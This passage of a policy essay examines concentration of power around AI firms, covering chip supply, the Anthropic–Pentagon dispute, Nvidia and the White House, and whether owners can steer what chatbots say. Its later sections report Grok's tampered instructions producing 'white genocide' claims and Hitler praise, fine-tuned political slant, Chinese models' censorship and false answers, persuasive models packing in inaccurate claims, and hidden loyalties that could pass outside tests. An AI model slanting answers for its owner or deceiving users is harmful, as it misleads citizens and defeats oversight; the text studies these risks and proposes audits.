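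Authorities have made a little more progress with deals in which a large firm hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology. The British competition authority decided it could review Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection as a merger, then cleared it. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would allow closer scrutiny of such deals, and that the Federal Trade Commission is considering whether to make companies report them. None of these steps has yet stopped the kind of deal between AI firms that worries critics most.

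### China's many developers and few chips

China has at least as much competition in models as the United States. Seven of the leading AI firms are Chinese, and most of them publish at least some of their models' parameters, which makes it harder for any of them to keep customers.

Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every model to take the top score on its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This average is compatible with the four-month lag for open-weight models because it covers a longer period.

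Chips are the main reason to treat China separately. Its companies own Huawei's Ascend chips, as well as Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with US export rules, such as the H20 and the MI308X. Epoch AI's figures leave out smuggled chips, so they probably understate what Chinese companies have. These companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill to restrict this, the Remote Access Security Act.

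One American law could therefore slow all seven developers at once, even though they compete with one another. Export controls meant to hold back Chinese AI could also give Huawei a position in China like the one Nvidia has elsewhere. If foreign chips became unavailable, the developers would need chips from Huawei, from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, or of their own design. Alibaba and DeepSeek are developing their own, but a start-up without their money would have little choice but to buy from Huawei or one of the smaller designers.

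### Whether automated research would let one firm pull away

On present evidence, ownership of computing power is concentrated and has become more so, while leadership in models is temporary and cheaper substitutes follow within months. Both could remain true for years, with cloud companies earning steady profits from model developers that keep overtaking one another.

Automated research could end that pattern by turning a lead of months into a lead of years, as Cotra fears. Open-weight developers would then be too far behind to limit what the leader could charge or do, unless they automated their own research soon afterwards.

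Much depends on whether AI research is limited more by ideas or by computing power. An AI system might propose a thousand promising experiments in a day, but the company would still need chips to run them. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the world makes more chips. A shortage of chips would then hold back the leader too, and Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies would have more power over it.

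The top of public rankings could keep changing often even if one company were pulling far ahead, because that company could keep its best system private and release weaker ones that compete normally. A better test would be for outsiders to measure, every few months, the gap between each company's strongest internal model and the best model available to the public. If that gap stayed about the same after companies had automated most of their research, fears of a permanent leader would look exaggerated. If it grew steadily at one company but stayed flat at its rivals, that company would be pulling away, even if it still sold no more than they did.

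## Whether firms direct governments or governments direct firms

A company that pulled far ahead of its rivals would still formally be subject to a government. Webb thinks that Beijing directs the Chinese companies and that Washington leaves the American ones to the market. In the story of Apex AI, a company's executives end up running the council that should supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect governments to stop a firm that behaves badly. When a firm gets officials to act in its interest, this is usually called capture. The opposite is command, in which officials make a firm act against its own interest. A political leader and a company can also form an alliance to help each other keep power at everyone else's expense.

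### How far Chinese firms obey Beijing

On 3 November 2020, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the share offering of Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba, two days before it was due to take place. Ant had expected to raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share offering in history. Ten days earlier, its founder, Jack Ma, had told a Shanghai conference that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. The following April, China's competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China. Ma had given up control of Ant by January 2023.

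This seems to fit Webb's picture of firms that do as they're told only partly, because regulators had let Ant grow for years before they acted. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, finds the same pattern across the industry in *High Wire* (2024). Officials are slow to restrain a booming business because they could be blamed for the lost growth. Once the top leaders signal displeasure, agencies compete to look tough and go too far. When the economy suffers, the leaders ease off. Beijing eased off from 2022, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting of entrepreneurs.

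If Zhang is right, Chinese firms have a good deal of freedom but can't tell in advance where it ends. That probably makes their leaders more careful than the written rules require. It also means a firm could do something dangerous with AI before anyone senior in Beijing took an interest.

The Chinese state also influences firms less openly, by buying small stakes in them. In April 2021, a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. State investors later bought a similar "golden share" in an Alibaba subsidiary. The regulator could already order a company to take down an app without owning shares, but a board seat also gives it a director who hears about plans early and whom the others would be unwise to outvote.

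Companies have had some influence over China's AI rules. An April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure that training data and generated text were true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could promise. After companies and scholars objected, the final version asked for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes how scholars, companies and rival ministries all shape such rules before the leadership approves them. Once a rule is final, though, the firms comply. New rules on AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off the affected products (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents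 as new rules loom*).

Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe in *Full Stack* (2025) how the Chinese government also supports every layer of the AI industry, with state investment funds, public laboratories and subsidised computing. But DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, and the state had not chosen it to lead the industry.

The firms and Beijing have disagreed most sharply over chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies had been testing and ordering it. To help Huawei and other Chinese chip makers, they had to give up computing power they were short of.

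Webb is right that a Chinese firm can't defy a clear order. She is less convincing if she means that Beijing decides what the firms build day to day. *AI 2027* describes China merging its AI research under one company, but nothing like that has happened to the seven leading Chinese firms. Ant's experience suggests that Xi could force such a merger within weeks.

### What American firms can buy

American firms can lobby the people who regulate them and try to influence who gets elected. For 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The election money is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want light national rules in place of state laws. Meta planned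 to spend $65 million on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stricter safeguards.

That makes $210 million by February 2026, nine months before the election, so it is a minimum. The five biggest builders of data centres planned to spend about 4,000 times as much on equipment and buildings in 2026, and they could increase their political budgets tenfold with little effect on their finances. But the money did not all support the same side, since Anthropic was funding candidates that its competitors' backers might want to defeat.

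The fight over state AI laws shows what this influence has achieved so far. Much of the industry wanted Congress to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop that ban from a budget bill. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

The firms have had more success weakening state laws. California's governor vetoed a demanding safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. New York's governor agreed to sign the state's RAISE Act only after the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

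A firm may not need to lobby if the economy depends on it. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after large businesses without being asked, because voters punish governments for lost jobs and growth. His argument fits AI unusually well now. Guggenberger, in the Los Angeles Times, cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis who credit AI with 39 percent of American economic growth in late 2025.

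Public bodies also depend on the firms' products. Sharma and Monalisa argue that governments increasingly use systems built by private firms to see, classify and predict, but that companies aren't replacing the state. They point to Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing while publishing its own views on national purpose. The depth of this dependence is hard to measure until a government tries to remove a supplier, as the United States did in February 2026.

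### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the department told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

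In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought current AI too unreliable to control such weapons, though he allowed that they might one day be vital. On surveillance, he said the law had fallen behind. Officials can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement. If both men meant what they said, they agreed about the uses but not about who had the right to rule them out.

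*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply-chain risk category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

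Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The health department did not tell staff to work out what depended on Claude until three days after the order. The Pentagon, which had the most to lose, gave itself six months to stop using it.

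Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public, and she struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 4 March, two days after signing a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email striking. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military is running it.

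On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority feared that an overly restricted model might stop working mid-operation. It didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

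The judges' concern is reasonable, because whoever trains a model decides what it will refuse, and a buyer can't test every situation. Forethought worries about hidden loyalties for the same reason. But the concern applies equally to a model from OpenAI or Google, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in that it stated its limits openly and would not drop them.

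The ruling could also weaken one of Forethought's proposed defences against a coup, AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally. If companies can lose their defence business over a refusal the Pentagon dislikes, fewer will build such refusals in. Seventeen former national security officials gave a similar warning in October, when they asked the full court to reconsider. In their brief, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they wrote that the decision would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor".

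*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies may use it.

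This dispute comes close to testing whether a government can limit a firm whose AI it already needs. Neither side clearly won, because the government hurt Anthropic but never made it obey. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. That is a serious loss, but a company with $16.8 billion in revenue in a single quarter could survive it. The government also could not entirely do without Anthropic. Within weeks of the ban, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model with advanced hacking skills, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

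Competition among AI firms helped the government. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Competition normally protects customers, because a firm can't impose unfair terms on people who can easily switch. The same ability to switch also makes it easier for an army to ignore a firm's refusal.

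### Export licences and the return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia wants to sell its best chips to China, but US law prevents it. The government is directing the firm here, though the terms have moved in Nvidia's favour when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had influence with the president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huang lobbied for months until the administration agreed, in December 2025, to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip. The government was to receive a quarter of the revenue. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to buyers including Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

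Huang's access got Nvidia permission to sell those chips, but it hasn't yet led to sales. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. In November the Commerce Department also issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

President Trump's part in Huang's return to Nvidia is a stranger case. Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's chairman said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to do so. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do" (Boyle, Green and Trentmann, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*). The news site Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting himself. He told CNBC only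 that he had been represented there, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

Trump likes to take credit, and the directors had their own strong reason to change course. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after Huang left, and its shares rose about 30 percent on the day the company announced his return. But the board acknowledged that it had relied on senior officials for its confidence that he posed no security risk, while the FBI's investigation was still open.

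It is hard to describe this as either the firm directing the government or the government directing the firm. The president overruled Nvidia's board, which is legally in charge of the company, for the benefit of Jensen Huang, who runs it. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) describes Huang as a trusted White House adviser on AI and a large donor to the president's ballroom project. Trump's holdings in Nvidia were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside managers run his portfolio without his involvement. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department decides on Nvidia's export licences, also pressed the board.

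None of this proves there was a bargain, since Trump's stated worries, about the stock market and about losing Huang to a Chinese firm, are what Lindblom would expect of any president. But the episode gives reason to doubt Forethought's hope that strong boards will restrain company leaders. Nvidia's directors gave way after Trump sided with the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors had given way to the staff and an investor in 2023.

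### An accord, an inquiry and a new Congress

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to a September Associated Press article, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

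The accord's provision for independent auditors is sensible, since Forethought and Altman have both asked for them. But a law would let a court or regulator act on a bad audit whatever the president thought. Under a voluntary accord, the pressure to comply comes mainly from the White House, which can apply it to one company and not to another. Anthropic signed four days after losing to the Pentagon in court, when it was in a poor position to refuse.

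The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been going on for weeks. The inquiry might be the kind of ordinary regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. But Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, which weakened its independence from him. If he could quietly speed up or drop the inquiry, he would have leverage over every company it covers.

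The November elections created a rival source of pressure. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate federal surveillance, the president's role at Nvidia and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

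Democrats can issue subpoenas much sooner than they can pass laws, because a subpoena needs only a committee majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Some of the incoming chairs are also lobbying against a single committee on AI, to protect their own jurisdiction. Dividing oversight among several committees would suit the companies, because each committee would know only part of what they are doing.

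Despite the industry's campaign spending, the election did not produce a friendly Congress. It also changed the debate over state laws. Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. This would make the national rule a minimum, the reverse of what the industry proposed. Democrats will also hold 30 of the 50 governorships, so more states may pass their own laws while Congress argues.

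### Signs of an alliance

A technology firm and a government may each want what the other can provide. A president might want help with surveillance, propaganda or staying in office, and a chief executive might want licences, contracts and protection from regulators. If they traded these, the usual checks would fail together, because the official who should stop the company would need its help. nonplus ranked such a partnership among the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. People who fear the firms mostly imagine captured officials, while people who trust governments imagine obedient companies, and both groups tend to assume that the firm and the state want different things.

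A single event rarely shows which of the three arrangements exists. Lobbying for a licence looks the same in all of them, and a president who praises a company may have captured it or been captured by it. The differences appear over time, mainly in three places.

| What to watch | Capture | Command | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open conflict of interest | Officials give way | The firm gives way and pays for it | Each side concedes something and the public bears the cost |
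| Treatment of rival firms | Rules suit the established firms as a group | Rules bind all firms alike | Rules spare the ally and fall on its competitors |
| A change of government | The firm wins over the new officials | The new officials use the same powers | The firm loses its protection, so it has a reason to keep the old leader in office |

A change of government matters most because it could give a firm allied with a leader a reason to support a coup. A firm that has captured officials in both parties can accept either election result, but one that depends on a single leader stands to lose a great deal if he leaves office, and it may have AI that could help him stay in power.

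On this evidence, Nvidia looks less like a conspirator than Trump's intervention suggests. It has been hiring Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers ahead of Huang's testimony to Congress, as a company would if it expected to work with whoever wins. But the president may now put more pressure on company leaders. The historian Tevi Troy told Boyle and colleagues that a president can make deals with chief executives without Congress.

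Project Meridian is a Pentagon panel that Pete Hegseth set up on 30 September to advise on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. In November, a federal judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The organisation running the project says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts.

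Outsiders could check that claim if they had the panel's recommendations and a list of the contracts the Pentagon awards over the next few years, including the limits on use that each supplier was allowed to keep. If SpaceX and Anduril won no more work than the quality of their products justified, the panel would appear to have given ordinary expert advice. If they won work without competition, or were allowed to keep the kind of restrictions that Anthropic lost its place over, the case for an alliance would be strong.

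## Whether an owner can shape what AI systems say and what people believe

A political leader allied with an AI company might want its help with propaganda, and several scenarios assume that the company could provide it. The Omega Team's news channels turn the public toward politicians the team favours, and the AI advisers in the Apex story tell citizens that a merger serves the national interest. For this to work in reality, a company must be able to change its system's output, the change must persist in everyday use, and the output must change people's minds.

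### How a company changes a system's answers

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text, and its answers tend to reflect what that text repeats. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After training on 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and cited China's "people's democracy". Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, so it was probably easier to influence than a large commercial model would be.

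A company can also adjust a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it on a smaller set of chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use this stage to determine much of how a model handles contested subjects and what it refuses to do.

The quickest way to shape what an AI system says is to change its system prompt, which is text that the company places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The change takes minutes and can affect every user at once. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) added instructions to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to make liberal and conservative versions. On a political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions, the conservative version on 6 percent, and the liberal version on none.

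### Grok's political outbursts in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on X, the social network Musk also owns. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added the instruction without permission.

Early on 14 May, somebody changed the instructions again. For several hours, Grok brought up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported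 that the company admitted someone had got around its review process for such changes. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change twice in three months. xAI promised more checks and began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

In July, after xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their instructions and are still predicting the next word. xAI later apologised and gave a different cause. It said a software update, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

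These episodes are good evidence that a few lines of text can change what a system tells a large audience within hours, but weaker evidence that an owner can do it well. Grok's replies were so absurd that users noticed almost at once, but an instruction to describe one candidate's tax plan slightly more warmly might have gone unnoticed for months. If xAI's explanations are true, the company had lost control of its own system, and Musk had not decided what it should say. He has wanted to decide, though, and in June 2025 he announced that Grok would correct the whole body of human knowledge and that xAI would then retrain it on the result.

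### Whether models share their makers' outlook

In the largest comparison of models by company and country, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They began with an ordinary request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the answer to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how the writer seemed to feel about Snowden, from very negative to very positive.

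American models writing in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did, and described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders less favourably. Models also differed within each country. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

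The contrast between Gemini and Grok matches the popular image of their companies. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok more than Gemini, and few people would say that Altman, Amodei and Musk share an outlook. Buyl and his colleagues didn't try to identify the causes because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models.

On ordinary left-right questions, a model's origin seems to matter less. *Large Means Left* (2025), which tested models in connection with a German federal election, found that they leaned left and that country of origin had no significant effect. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3 percent of models in the economically left-wing, socially liberal quarter of a political map. Companies with such different owners are unlikely to have chosen the same position, so similar training text and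 fine-tuning are better explanations. We would also expect this similarity if, as Webb believes, a narrow group of people builds these systems.

Both results can be true, because models that all lean the same way can still differ in how far they lean. The answers also depend on the test. *Progressive in Principle* cites another study in which translating a set of German election questions into English moved the models' positions by 3.5 points.

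### Political refusals in Chinese models

The evidence of deliberate control is stronger in China. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, and asked each question 100 times. Many of the questions concerned events and people that the government censors online. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

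| Model | Origin | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | China | 10% |
| Five versions of GPT and Llama | United States | 0 to 3% |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

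Censored training text could explain some of this, because a model can't repeat information that was missing from its training data. Pan and Xu therefore asked the same questions in English. The Chinese models refused less often in English, but language made much less difference than country of origin. The gap between the countries also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of skill is an unlikely cause. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Those rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, but no other explanation fits the pattern as well.

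Refusals are also an imperfect measure of censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) points out that a model sometimes declines because it lacks information about a person. Counting only refusals also misses answers that avoid the request without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels, and this error may be larger. In a test of four Chinese models, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that such answers made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

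In China, then, models reflect the state's outlook more than their owners'. American companies' models also reflect some of that outlook, though the companies don't intend it. Waight and her colleagues found text matching state-coordinated news in 3.1 million documents of a public Chinese-language training collection, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. An owner who wants a neutral model therefore has to take steps to make it neutral.

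### How far a conversation moves people

Fisher and her colleagues gave each of 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without saying which. Each participant asked it about obscure subjects, such as a 1900 wildlife law, and then played a mayor dividing money among four city services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

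This experiment resembles everyday use, because most people treated the chatbot like a search engine and began by asking what the subject was. But people are easier to persuade on subjects they hardly know, and the researchers measured opinions right after the conversation. The neutral version of the chatbot also made participants from both parties more liberal on one kind of topic, so an owner can shift opinion without intending to.

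Much larger experiments tested familiar issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, raised agreement by 11.8 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points.

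Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked much better, though it made the models less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. A small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o after the researchers trained a second model to pick its best replies, so the leading firms cannot keep persuasive skill to themselves.

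In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI competed with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned bonuses for doing well. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Much of its advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

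The effects faded, but not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI had also persuaded people to give more to charity than canvassers had, but it made no detectable difference when researchers offered them a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

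None of these conversations included a second persuader arguing the other side. Two equally persuasive chatbots with opposite aims would probably cancel out much of each other's effect. Distrust can also reduce the effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive with those who had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Fisher's participants, however, were no less affected when they noticed the bias themselves, so a warning from someone else may work better than a user's own suspicion.

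Competition protects people only if they hear more than one side. Someone who relies on a single AI agent, as von Thun expects many people to do, might hear only one. The 2026 study adds that even if every campaign had the same AI, the companies that build it would decide which positions it would argue for.

### From a measured effect to votes

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and the owner of a popular assistant wants one candidate to win. The assistant makes a one-sided case in a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments. The effect is 12.9 points immediately afterwards and 1.9 points some months later. Most people whose agreement rises from 20 to 33 will still vote as before, so suppose that one voter in 100 switches for every 4 points of average movement.

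If 10 percent of voters, or a million people, have the conversation just before the election, 3.2 percent of them, or 32,250 people, switch candidates. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 64,500 votes.

| Share of voters who have the conversation | Change in margin if it took place months earlier | Change in margin if it took place just before the vote |
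|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 votes | 6,450 votes |
| 10% | 9,500 votes | 64,500 votes |
| 50% | 47,500 votes | 322,500 votes |

The share of voters reached affects the result most. Raising it from 1 to 50 percent multiplies the result by 50, while timing multiplies it by about seven. The share also has the least evidence behind it, because the participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters may want to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long. The rate at which opinions become votes is also a guess, since the experiments measured agreement with policies, not support for candidates. If it took a 20-point shift in opinion to make one voter in 100 switch, every figure in the table would be a fifth as large.

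An owner could reach more people by slanting ordinary answers slightly, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. Each answer would presumably have less effect than a long argument, but users would come back the next day and see more of them. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated exposure add up or wear off, and this matters more to these scenarios than whether a chatbot becomes a point or two more persuasive. Small effects can be enough to decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, though nobody could have known beforehand that so few votes would decide the election.

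### What published rules and audits can verify

The main public safeguard is a published model spec, or set of behaviour rules. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Under Anthropic's, Claude should treat contested political questions even-handedly and generally not volunteer opinions on them. Such rules give outsiders a standard to judge a model against, so if Claude began to campaign for a candidate, anyone could show that it had broken Anthropic's policy. But outsiders cannot tell from a published document whether the company has also given the model other instructions.

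Grok is a useful test of publishing an AI system's instructions, because xAI was already posting Grok's when the July episode happened. Readers could see the line about politically incorrect claims and check when xAI removed it. But if old instructions did return through a separate software update, the published file did not show all the instructions Grok received.

Researchers can also test a model from outside, as Buyl's and Pan's teams did, by recording its answer to a particular question on a particular day and asking again after each update. Such tests can't easily establish why the model gives that answer or whether it tells other users something else, so a model with a hidden loyalty could pass them.

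Auditors inside the company could learn more. They could have used the record of changes to Grok's instructions to check xAI's account of the May episode, including who made the change, who approved it and how long it lasted. Examining the fine-tuning data and the guidance given to the people who rate answers would help them tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one. The outside auditors that six companies accepted in the White House accord could do this work if the companies gave them access to those records.

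Governments can also require neutrality. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Buyl and his colleagues had warned against this kind of rule, because people disagree about what neutral means and officials can define it to suit themselves. They prefer that companies disclose the choices that shape a model's outlook, and that governments prevent a few models from dominating.

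During an election campaign, auditors could ask the same political questions every day from ordinary accounts in different regions and compare the answers with the company's record of changes. This would catch a change as crude as Grok's within hours and might catch a subtle one within weeks. The auditors would have to keep their accounts secret, because the company could otherwise give them neutral answers while slanting everyone else's.

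## Whether the harm would be permanent, and what scenarios can show

If a company slants its chatbot's answers before an election, voters can still remove the winner at the next one. But several of the scenarios end in harm that nobody could correct later. How seriously to take them depends on whether the harm could be permanent and on how much a story about the future can prove.

### What each account makes urgent

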